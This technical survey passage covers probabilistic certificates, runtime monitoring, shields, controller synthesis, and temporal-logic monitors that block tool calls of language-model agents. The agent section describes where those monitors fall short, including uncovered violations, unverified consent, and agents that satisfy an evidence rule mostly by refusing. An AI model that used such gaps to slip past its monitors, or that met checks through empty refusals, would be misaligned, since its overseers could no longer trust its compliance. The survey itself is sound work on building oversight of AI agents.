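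Take a loading bay where parcels wait for the cart. At each step, one parcel arrives with probability 0.3 or one leaves with probability 0.7. The bay starts with 2 parcels, the process stops when the bay is empty, and 10 parcels are unsafe. Let x be the number of parcels and

V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10)

This function is positive everywhere and equals 1 at x = 10. A new parcel multiplies V by 7/3 and a departure multiplies it by 3/7, so from any x between 1 and 9

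E[V(next state)] = (0.3 · 7/3 + 0.7 · 3/7) · V(x) = (0.7 + 0.3) · V(x) = V(x)

The probability of reaching 10 parcels is therefore at most V(2) = (7/3)⁻⁸, or about 0.0011. This is slightly higher than the exact probability, about 0.0009, because V is still positive when the bay is empty, even though the danger is over by then.

Solving the Markov chain's equations also gives the exact answer here, but it takes one equation per state. If the limit were a million parcels, the chain would have a million states, while the calculation with V would stay the same length.

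The certificate also covers some uncertainty about the model. If the probability p of an arrival is below 0.3, V falls on average, so the bound of 0.0011 holds for every p up to 0.3, even if p changes from step to step. It doesn't hold for p = 0.31, where V rises by about 2 per cent per step on average. The engineer then needs another function, such as (0.69/0.31)^(x−10), which gives a bound of about 0.0017.

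In a reach-avoid task, the system must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way. A supermartingale V can prove this if it also falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average at every step before the goal. The function (7/3)^(x−10) does not fall on average, but V(x) = 2^(x−10) does. Since 0.3 · 2 + 0.7 · ½ = 0.95, it loses an average of 5 per cent of its value per step, which is more than 0.00009 as long as the bay contains any parcels. V can't be negative, so it can't keep falling like this forever, and with probability 1 the bay eventually either becomes empty or reaches 10 parcels. Since V(2) is about 0.0039, the bay becomes empty before it reaches 10 parcels with probability at least 0.996. The bound on the failure probability is weaker than before, but the certificate now also covers reaching the goal.

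### From reach-avoid tasks to omega-regular properties

Many requirements have no final goal. For example, the bay should become empty again and again. Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy published certificates for all omega-regular properties in 2024. They use a Streett automaton, which is deterministic and has a list of pairs of sets (A, B). It accepts a trace if, for every pair, visiting A infinitely often implies visiting B infinitely often. The automaton runs alongside the system, as in LTL model checking. For each pair, the engineer needs a function V that is never negative and whose expected value after the next step

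- is at most V − ε in states that are in A but not in B,
- is at most V + M in states in B, for some fixed M, and
- is at most V in all other states.

V can rise when the system visits B, and it falls when the system visits A but not B. If the system visited A infinitely often but B only finitely often, V would have to fall without limit, which is impossible because V is never negative. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy make this argument precise using a theorem about random sequences that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund proved in 1971, and so show that the property holds with probability 1.

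Suppose that the loading bay has no upper limit and continues to receive parcels after it becomes empty. Let A be the set of states with parcels waiting, and let B contain only the state with an empty bay. The function V(x) = x is enough, because it falls by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step on average while parcels are waiting and can rise by at most 1 from an empty bay. The bay therefore becomes empty infinitely often with probability 1. A reach-avoid certificate could prove only that it becomes empty at least once.

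Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also gave an algorithm that searches for a controller and its certificates together. The engineer chooses polynomials with unknown coefficients, and the algorithm finds suitable coefficients if any exist, provided that the certificate's expected value after a step is also a polynomial. A prototype solved several example problems. The certificates can show that a property holds with probability 1, but they can't establish a lower bound below 1, such as 0.99. In 2025, Thomas Henzinger, Kaushik Mallik and colleagues published certificates for such lower bounds, also for all omega-regular properties.

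### Certificates that neural networks learn

Polynomials may be too simple for a complicated system. A neural network can represent many more functions, and a program can train it to be a certificate:

1. Collect sample transitions from simulations of the system.
2. Train the network to meet the certificate's conditions on these samples.
3. Check with a solver whether the network meets the conditions in every state.
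4. If it does not, add the states where it fails to the samples and train again.

Only the third step has to be trustworthy. A badly trained network wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening and colleagues applied this idea to hardware in *Neural Model Checking* (2024). As in ordinary LTL model checking, they translate the negation of the specification into a Büchi automaton and run it alongside the circuit. A neural network assigns a number to each pair of circuit state and automaton state. This number must never rise and must fall by at least a fixed amount whenever the automaton leaves an accepting state. Since the number has a lower limit, the automaton can visit accepting states only finitely often, so no run of the circuit violates the specification.

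In the original design of the four-state cart, the pair (cruise, ALARM) is accepting and can follow itself forever. The condition would require the pair's number to be lower than itself, so no certificate exists. After the engineer removes the transition from *meet* to *cruise*, no reachable accepting pair has a successor, so giving every pair the number 0 gives a valid certificate.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained their networks on random runs of the circuits and checked the networks with a satisfiability solver. They reported that the method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers on a set of standard hardware designs. A circuit has finitely many states, which a solver can handle as strings of bits, without approximation.

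For continuous systems, checking a certificate can take too much computation. A common method evaluates the conditions on a grid of states and uses a limit on how fast the functions can change to cover the states in between. With 100 points per variable, a system with 4 variables needs 100 million points, and one with 12 variables, such as the quadrotor, needs 10²⁴. So even if certificates take far less computation to check than to find, as ARIA argues, checking them may still take a lot. Tools can use a finer grid only where it is needed, or compute bounds for whole boxes of states, but the computation still tends to grow quickly with the number of variables.

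### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A system of two components, each with a million states, has 10¹² joint states, so engineers would prefer to check the components separately. But a component rarely satisfies its specification in every environment. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which Pnueli introduced, each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds as long as the assumption does.

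In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) give each component a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. From a safe state, any input that meets the assumption must lead to another safe state, and in every safe state the output must meet the guarantee. When engineers connect components, they must also check that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption.

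Suppose that a planner tells the cart's motor how fast to go, and the motor reports the actual speed back:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | actual speed ≤ 1.3 m/s | commanded speed ≤ 1.0 m/s |
| Motor | commanded speed ≤ 1.2 m/s | actual speed ≤ 1.3 m/s |

Each guarantee implies the other component's assumption, so the connected system keeps both guarantees. The argument proceeds one time step at a time, so it isn't circular even though each component relies on the other. If both components start in safe states, their first outputs meet the guarantees. Those outputs then serve as inputs that lead both components to safe states at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

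The planner's guarantee, "commanded speed ≤ 1.0", can be stronger than the motor's assumption, "commanded speed ≤ 1.2". Any condition in between, such as "commanded speed ≤ 1.1", follows from the guarantee and implies the assumption. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) calls such a condition a bridge formula and uses it to combine separate proofs.

Engineers may also have several contracts for the same component, where a contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. *Pacti* (2023) describes two ways to combine them. Suppose one contract for a cart guarantees short braking distances on a dry floor, and another guarantees accurate steering for loads under 200 kg. Under their conjunction, each guarantee holds whenever its own assumption does, so the cart must still steer accurately with a light load on a wet floor. The other operation assumes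 both a dry floor and a light load and guarantees nothing if either assumption fails, so an engineer who uses it by mistake loses the steering guarantee on wet floors.

Capucci and Myers extend the method from yes-or-no conditions to Lyapunov functions. Such a function measures how far a system is from equilibrium, and engineers prove stability by showing that it decreases. If a disturbance acts on the system, the function may rise, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance.

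Let x be the error in the cart's speed, with x′ = −x + a. The function x² changes at a rate of −2x² + 2xa, which is at most −x² + a². Suppose the speed error also affects the steering error y, with y′ = −y + cx for some constant c. In the same way, y² changes at a rate of at most −y² + c²x². The sum x² + y² therefore changes at a rate of at most

−(1 − c²)x² − y² + a²

If c = 0.5, the first two terms are negative, so the sum is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. If c = 1.5, the first term is positive and the proof fails, even though the system is stable. The engineer can repair the proof by using 3x² + y², whose rate of change is at most −0.75x² − y² + 3a². Capucci and Myers' rule for connecting components includes this check that enough of the decrease remains after one component disturbs the next. If the check fails, the engineer may only need to scale the functions differently.

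Capucci and Myers use category theory to give one set of rules for finite machines, systems of differential equations and partially observable Markov decision processes. One rule transfers a proof from a simplified model to a detailed one if the simplified model reproduces the detailed model's behaviour at a coarser level. They present the mathematics but no implementation.

Capucci and Myers's rules for yes-or-no conditions cover safety, meaning that a system stays within a set of safe states. Liveness is harder because circular assumptions can fail. Suppose two carts meet at a crossing, and each cart's contract guarantees that it will eventually go if the other does. Both contracts hold if neither cart ever moves, so together they don't guarantee that either cart crosses. Capucci and Myers plan to extend their framework to omega-regular properties by running each system alongside a Büchi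 or Streett automaton and using supermartingale certificates.

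## Checking and enforcing specifications while the system runs

The proofs described so far cover every trajectory of a system, but they need a model of the system and scale poorly to large neural controllers. A monitor is a program that checks only the current trajectory as it unfolds, so it avoids both limits and works even when nobody can inspect the controller. But it can't show whether trajectories that haven't happened would satisfy the specification. If the monitor can also block or change the system's actions, it can prevent some violations instead of only reporting them.

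### Three verdicts

A monitor has to evaluate a trajectory before it ends. LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, makes a formula true or false on the warehouse cart's log up to any point, but later readings can change that value. At t=4, F docked is false because the cart has not docked, but it becomes true one second later when the cart docks. G ¬breach is true at t=4, but it would become false if the next reading showed a breach, which it could.

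Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), therefore use three verdicts. For a finite trace u and an LTL formula φ, the verdict is

- true if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- false if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ, and
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

A trace with the verdict "true" is called a good prefix, and one with the verdict "false" a bad prefix. Both verdicts are final because any extension of a good or bad prefix is a prefix of the same kind.

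The definition also requires the monitor to report a violation as early as possible. Suppose that the cart must dock, but must never dock after a fault in its charging contacts:

F docked ∧ G(fault → G ¬docked)

If the fault occurs before the cart has docked, the verdict is immediately false because no continuation can satisfy both halves of the formula, even though neither half has failed by itself.

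### Building a monitor

A program can construct the monitor from the formula with the automata used for model checking:

1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton.
2. Delete every state from which the automaton has no accepting run. Any finite trace that the remaining automaton can read has a continuation that satisfies φ.
3. Make the result deterministic with the subset construction, which tracks the set of states the automaton could be in. If this set becomes empty, no continuation satisfies φ.
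4. Do the same for ¬φ. If its set becomes empty, every continuation satisfies φ.
5. Run both automata side by side. Output "false" when the set for φ is empty, "true" when the set for ¬φ is empty, and "?" otherwise.

For R1, or G ¬breach, the first automaton has a single state and gets stuck only when it reads *breach*. The automaton for the negation, F breach, never gets stuck, because a breach could always come later, so the monitor outputs "?" until a breach occurs and "false" from then on. For R3, or F docked, only the automaton for the negation can get stuck, so the monitor outputs "?" until the cart docks and "true" from then on. For "the cart recharges infinitely often", or GF charging, neither automaton ever gets stuck and the monitor always outputs "?", because every finite log has one continuation in which the cart keeps returning to its charger and another in which it never charges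 again.

The table shows what the monitors output on the cart's log.

| Formula | t=0 to t=4 | t=5 | Final verdicts the monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬breach | ? | ? | false |
| F docked | ? | true | true |
| ¬breach U docked | ? | true | true, false |
| G ¬breach ∧ F docked | ? | ? | false |
| GF charging | ? | ? | none |

As with LTLf, the monitor's worst-case size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But when Bauer and colleagues tested the method on a published collection of specifications from practice, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. The monitor only has to be built once, and each event then takes one step in an automaton. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) measured this step at about a microsecond, regardless of the trace's length.

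### Which properties a monitor can decide

Bauer and colleagues adopt a definition of monitorability from Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. A property is monitorable if every finite trace u has some finite continuation v such that uv is a good or a bad prefix. This means the monitor never reaches a point after which it can only output "?". R1 and R3 are monitorable, but GF charging is not.

The version of R2 without a deadline, G(close → F slow), isn't monitorable either. The cart could always still satisfy it by slowing down later, or violate it by meeting someone new and never slowing down. The same is true of "every request is eventually answered", the standard example of a temporal specification. R2's two-second deadline makes the property monitorable, because three fast readings in a row form a bad prefix.

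Monitors suit more than safety properties, although some researchers had believed otherwise. For example, a monitor can confirm R3 because it is a co-safety property, which means that every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. Bauer and colleagues show that some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. One example is R1 ∧ R3, which is monitorable because a breach is always possible and would settle the matter. However, its monitor can never confirm the requirement, and it misses some violations, such as a cart that keeps its distance but drives around forever.

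*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) uses a weaker definition, under which a property is monitorable if at least one trace has a good or bad prefix. "The cart starts docked and recharges infinitely often" counts as monitorable, because a cart that starts in the aisle violates it immediately. But if the cart starts docked, the monitor will never reach a verdict. An engineer who reads that a tool handles all monitorable properties should check which definition its developers used.

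All these verdicts allow for continuations that the system can't produce, such as a cart docking after losing its wheels. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define monitors that also use a model of the system and account for what an observer can see. Such a monitor outputs "false" when the property fails on every trajectory of the model that is consistent with the observations. It can reject R3 as soon as the observer sees the wheels come off, if the model has no trajectory in which a cart without wheels docks. If the observer can't see the wheels, the verdict stays at "?".

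### What halting can enforce

A monitor that controls the system's actions can prevent violations as well as report them. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor whose only power is to halt the system can enforce only safety properties.

To prevent a trajectory, the monitor must halt the system after some finite beginning of it, and it would also halt every other trajectory with that beginning. Every forbidden trajectory therefore has a finite beginning whose continuations are all forbidden, which is the definition of a safety property. A monitor can't enforce R3 by halting. If it halts the cart before docking, it may cut off a trajectory that would have satisfied R3, and if it never halts the cart, it permits one that circles forever. It also can't enforce the secrecy requirement on the cart's cargo, because that requirement depends on trajectories other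 than the current one.

Not every safety property can be enforced, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the event that completes the violation. "The cart docks within ten minutes" is a safety property, but no monitor can stop time from passing, and halting the cart would guarantee the violation. Basin (2012) later refined Schneider's result to overcome several limitations of its setting.

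Monitors that edit a system's actions can also enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Researchers have proved this by modelling such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress an action that the system attempts or insert one that it didn't attempt. Suppose the warehouse's stock program moves a parcel between shelves by removing it from one list and adding it to another, and every removal must eventually be followed by an addition. The monitor can hold back each removal until the program issues the matching addition, then carry out both. If the addition never comes, neither change takes place and the requirement still holds. This works only if the program can carry on as though the removal had already happened. The monitor couldn't hold back a cart's braking command in this way, because the cart can't wait for a later command before it brakes.

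### Shields

Halting at the last moment is also too late for R1. A cart that is 3 m from a person and moving at 3 m/s has not violated the requirement, but it can no longer avoid doing so. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields, programs that sit between a controller and the system it controls. A shield passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, and its designers try to make it interfere as little as possible. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield can give the learning agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct an unsafe choice afterwards.

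The designer first computes the states from which the system can still avoid a violation. Take a cart whose distance d to a person is a whole number of metres and whose speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s. Each second, the controller lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the cart then drives at the new speed for one second. The person either stands still or steps back. The computation has three steps:

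1. Start with all states in which d is at least 2.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

Each state is a pair (d, v). The first round removes (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3), because even braking leads to a breach. The second round removes (4, 3), because even braking leads to (2, 2), which the first round removed. The third round removes nothing. In the remaining states, d is at least 2 m when v is 0 or 1 m/s, 3 m when v is 2 m/s, and 5 m when v is 3 m/s.

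Suppose the cart is in (5, 2) and the controller, which may be a neural network, tries to accelerate. This could lead to (2, 3), which is outside the set, so the shield replaces the action. Keeping the speed could lead to (3, 2), which is inside the set, so the shield can choose that action instead. In (3, 2), only braking is safe. Every state in the set has at least one safe action, so the shield can always choose one.

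For a temporal formula, the designer runs the same computation on pairs of a system state and a monitor state and excludes the pairs in which the monitor outputs "false". For R2, the monitor state counts the fast readings since the cart last came close. The computation has to go through all the pairs, so growth in the number of states limits it as it limits model checking.

Unlike a monitor that only reports, a shield needs a model that lists, for each state and action, every state that could come next. The model doesn't need to include probabilities or describe the controller, so the controller can be much more complicated than the model. The guarantee holds only if the list is complete. If the model omits the fact that braking sometimes fails to slow the cart on a wet floor, the cart can go from (3, 2) to a distance of 1 m even though the shield chose to brake.

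A model can also allow more behaviour than any shield can guard against. If the person may step 1 m towards the cart at any time and the cart can't reverse, the computation removes the states with d = 2, then those with d = 3, and so on until none are left, so the shield has no safe action to allow. Even a correct shield for R1 doesn't ensure R3, since a cart that never moves satisfies R1 as long as people don't approach it.

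### Rules for agents that call tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool, such as a database search or a refund function, and reads the result. Its trace is the sequence of tool calls, each with a name, arguments and a result. Software can inspect a call before it runs and block it, just as Schneider's monitor halts a program.

Three recent papers write rules about these traces in temporal languages: *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) and *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026). The rule "no refund without prior approval" shows how the languages differ.

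Xiao and colleagues write it in LTLf, with predicates that a program can evaluate on each call:

(¬Call(refund) U Call(approve)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund)

After one approval, this formula permits any number of refunds for any orders, unless the engineer adds a predicate that compares the order numbers.

Kamath and colleagues provide five templates, Before, After, Forall, Exists and Seq, which they translate into first-order logic. Their version would be

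Before(refund(order = o₁), True, approve(order = o₂), o₁ == o₂)

The rule means that every refund at time t must have an approval of the same order at an earlier time t′. The condition "True" applies the rule to all refunds. A rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to data held by the tools, such as a customer's original payment method.

Elkoussy and Perez combine LTL operators with variables that range over values in the trace, and they also include a Before predicate. Before(approve, refund) compares only the first approval with the first refund, and it is false if either never occurs. An agent that correctly refunds nothing would therefore violate it, so the engineer has to write Called(refund) → Before(approve, refund) instead.

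AgentLTL's example formula G(search → F cite) is meant to require a citation after every search. But the paper's formal definitions evaluate predicates such as Called over the whole trace, whatever the current step, so the formula, read literally, also accepts an agent that cites something before searching but not after. The benchmark mostly uses dedicated predicates to express order instead.

### What the monitors guarantee

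Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, lets a call through only if the trace, with that call added, can still be continued in a way that satisfies the specification. This is the same as blocking every call that would make the verdict "false". A solver for logical formulas searches for such a continuation. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call, so a slow check can't let a violation through. Agent-C then makes the language model generate a different call.

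Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complied before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C returns. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. It establishes only that a compliant continuation exists, not that the agent will follow it. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C can't force the agent to close the last one, and it ends the run in an error state if that file stays open.

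Xiao and colleagues handle unfinished obligations with four verdicts: permanently true, permanently false, true for now and false for now. The last two are what the verdict would be if the session ended at this point. For example, G(refund → F confirm) requires a confirmation message after every refund, so after a refund the formula is false for now. Their system, ContrAgent, lets the agent continue because it blocks only calls that would make a formula permanently false. If the confirmation is still missing when the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent, and it records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, blocking during the run and checking the finished log find the same violations.

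Each rule in ContrAgent is an assume-guarantee contract, so if a policy service breaks the assumption by supplying invalid data, the monitor can attribute the failure to the service instead of the agent. To save time, the software rewrites the formula after each call instead of building the full automaton. It reports a violation only when the rewritten formula simplifies to "false", which can happen after a violation has already become unavoidable.

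### Effects on safety and usefulness

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. With Agent-C, all five language models complied with the rules in every run. This follows from the design if the scoring uses the same rules, so it matters more whether the agents could still complete their tasks. With Agent-C, the share of retail tasks completed within the rules rose from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-32B. The checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

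Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks that did not go through.

| Method | Success (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91 | 32 |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second language model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
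| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

When the agent used a weaker model, safety fell to 45 per cent with rules in the prompt but stayed at 98 per cent with ContrAgent, because ContrAgent's verdicts don't depend on the agent's model. However, ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68 per cent.

A deterministic monitor still catches only the violations its rules cover. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded violations from the same benchmark, their contracts caught 75.1 per cent. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised this to only 75.4 per cent, so they conclude that most of the missed violations fell outside the contracts. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work, so an independent replication would be useful.

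### The AgentLTL benchmark

Elkoussy and Perez measured how well agents follow a prescribed procedure. Their benchmark has 12 task templates, with loops, branches and lists to process, at five levels of difficulty. The tools have uninformative names and do simple arithmetic. In one template, the agent calls tool_a with 1, then 2 and so on, adds each even result once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches or exceeds a target. With a target of 10, the first two calls return 2 and 5, so the total is 2 + 10 = 12 and the agent should stop. Correct traces contain 2 to 50 calls.

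A program derives the constraints for each task from a correct trace and sorts them into six layers, with different weights:

- the right branch (2)
- arguments given in the prompt (1.5)
- the order of the whole sequence (4)
- the order of pairs of calls (3)
- the number of calls (3)
- exact arguments, including computed values (1)

The compliance score is 1 minus the violated constraints' share of the total weight. With one constraint in each layer, an agent that violated only the order of the whole sequence would score 1 − 4/14.5, or about 0.72.

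Seven models attempted the tasks in three settings, with 360 runs per model in each. In the baseline, the software only scores the finished trace. Under block-and-warn, it blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. Under soft-block, it also ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. The last column shows how often the final answer was correct in the baseline.

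| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% |

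Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, most of all for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the two models with the highest baseline scores got slightly worse. The share of correct answers rose by only about 2 percentage points on average. Following the procedure and getting the right answer are separate skills here, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was usually right but often made its calls in the wrong order, while Qwen3-Next-80B mostly followed the procedure but was wrong more than half the time.

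Average compliance was 0.747 with soft-block, lower than the baseline's 0.764. Elkoussy and Perez attribute this to agents being unable to recover from their mistakes once a run has ended. They write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but their figures show this for only three. It was the best setting for Qwen3.5-397B.

The software intervened most often to enforce constraints on arguments given in the prompt (61,111 times) and on the order of the whole sequence (62,811 times). The paper defines the first kind as requiring a call with certain arguments somewhere in the trace, and the second as requiring the prescribed calls to occur in order, possibly with others in between. The agent could always satisfy both later, so neither kind has a bad prefix. The software therefore seems to apply a stricter test during the run than the published semantics allows, and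 some of the blocked calls may have been harmless.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simpler tasks. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correctness of the answer, and a quarter from similarity to the correct trace.

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
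| New procedures | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| New tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 because the trained model stopped cycling through tools without making progress. The gains on new procedures and new names suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences, although each test had only 39 tasks. It still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branches. Training also rewarded correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the temporal specification.

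### What tool calls leave out

A trace of tool calls records little of the state of the world. The call cancel_order(123) looks the same whether the parcel is on the shelf or already on a lorry. Kamath and colleagues' rules can look up the order's status before the call, but the database may be out of date. Likewise, a result of "ok" does not prove that the customer received the refund.

Shields deal with effects by using a model of what each action can do. None of the three agent systems has such a model. Agent-C checks whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules, but not whether the tools could carry out that continuation. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C will allow the agent to open a file even when the tool for closing files is broken.

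Blocking a call can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example if the agent has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another. Xiao and colleagues point out that hiding a tool's result from the agent does not undo what the tool has done.

Rules also assume that arguments have a particular meaning. A limit such as amount ≤ 42 works only if every tool uses the same currency. Some of the policies in Kamath and colleagues' tests require the customer's explicit consent, so the researchers added a tool called action_confirmed that records it. A rule can ensure that this call comes before a purchase, but not that the customer actually agreed, because it doesn't examine the conversation.

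Xiao and colleagues' study of a customer-service benchmark shows how much the choice of rules can affect measured compliance. They wrote 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that need facts from the database. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but it broke at least one rule on every such task. Almost all of its successful traces broke the same rule, which forbids sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed four times without a violation rose from zero to 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three areas.

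Elkoussy and Perez also tried to check the content of answers. Their agents answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in software projects, and a rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule. When a stricter prompt told the agents to answer only from evidence, the two larger models satisfied the rule more often, but mostly by refusing. An answer that passes can also be wrong if it pairs a function with the wrong file and both happen to appear in the tool outputs.

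## Building and training controllers from specifications

A shield corrects an existing controller. Engineers can also build a controller directly from a formula, which is called synthesis, or train one by trial and error with the formula as its goal. Synthesis requires a model of everything the environment can do, and it produces a proof that the controller satisfies the formula. Training requires only a system or simulator to practise on, but it rarely produces such a proof.

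### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis treats the controller and its environment as two players. At each step, the environment chooses the inputs, such as where people stand, and the controller responds with an action. Their choices produce an infinite trace, and the controller wins if the trace satisfies the formula. A specification is realisable if the controller has a strategy that wins no matter what the environment does.

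Realisability is stricter than satisfiability. Suppose the warehouse cart must sound its horn exactly one second before anyone comes close, written G(horn ↔ X close). Many traces satisfy this formula, but no controller can guarantee it, because people can stay away after the horn sounds or come close when it hasn't. Pnueli (2006) uses a similar example in *Synthesis of Designs* and notes that such a specification "requires clairvoyance".

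The computation behind the shield for R1 solves a game of this kind. For R3, which requires the cart to dock eventually, the program adds states instead of removing them. It starts with the docked states and repeatedly adds every state in which some action leads into the set, whatever the environment does. If the set grows to include the starting state, the controller can dock the cart by always choosing an action that leads to a state added earlier. For "the cart docks again and again", the program also removes any docked state from which the cart can't force another docking, and repeats the whole computation until nothing changes.

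### Why LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time

For an arbitrary LTL formula, the players move on pairs of a system state and an automaton state. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, then determinizes it. The game needs a deterministic automaton, as a Markov decision process does, because resolving nondeterminism would require guessing what comes next, and the guess may be wrong. Each of the two steps can increase the size exponentially, as with LTLf.

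An example shows why the second exponential is sometimes unavoidable. A dispatcher reads out a list of n-bit shelf codes, one bit per step, then gives a signal and reads out one more code. The cart must answer whether that code was on the list. An LTL formula whose length grows only as n² can express this task by comparing each code on the list, bit by bit, with the one after the signal.

The dispatcher may ask about any code, so the cart has to store the whole set of codes on the list. There are 2ⁿ possible codes, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. If two sets led to the same memory state, the cart would give a wrong answer about some code that belongs to only one of them. For n=5, a controller needs about 4.3 billion memory states.

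Even deciding whether a controller exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann et al., 2011) reports that this result discouraged many practitioners from ever trying synthesis on a sizeable system.

### The GR(1) fragment

Piterman, Pnueli and Sa’ar (2005), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, proposed a fragment of LTL that avoids the translation. Its name, GR(1), stands for generalised reactivity of rank 1, and its formulas have the form

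(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Each p is an assumption about the environment, and each q is a guarantee the controller must provide. The p's and q's contain no temporal operators. The engineer also gives each player initial conditions and rules for its moves, such as "the cart moves at most one cell at a time". These rules express the safety requirements.

The algorithm takes the guarantees in turn. For each qⱼ it builds a set of winning states:

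1. Start with the states where qⱼ holds and from which the controller can go on to the next guarantee.
2. Add the states from which the controller can force the game into the set in one step.
3. Add the states from which it can keep some assumption pᵢ false until the game enters the set, or forever.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Then remove any states in step 1 from which the controller can no longer reach the next guarantee, and start again.

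Bloem and colleagues show that this takes at most on the order of m·n·N² operations, where N is the number of game states and each operation handles a whole set of states at once. Their paper corrects earlier analyses that gave a higher bound. The bound is polynomial in N, but N is exponential in the number of variables, so ten more yes-or-no variables multiply the bound by about a million. They used the method to synthesise a buffer from an IBM tutorial and an arbiter that decides which component may use a shared bus on a chip.

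GR(1) can also handle properties that engineers supply as deterministic Büchi automata. For example, the untimed version of R2, G(close → F slow), becomes GF idle when engineers add an automaton with two states, IDLE and WAITING, to the game.

However, GR(1) can't express several separate conditions of the form "if p happens infinitely often, so does q". Suppose the cart serves two aisles and must keep delivering to each aisle that keeps becoming clear:

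(GF clear_A → GF deliver_A) ∧ (GF clear_B → GF deliver_B)

The nearest GR(1) formula is (GF clear_A ∧ GF clear_B) → (GF deliver_A ∧ GF deliver_B). If someone blocks aisle B forever, this formula lets the cart neglect aisle A as well.

*Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, by Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, extends the fragment to programs that work with integers and real numbers. The games for these programs can have infinitely many states, so the bound with N² no longer applies.

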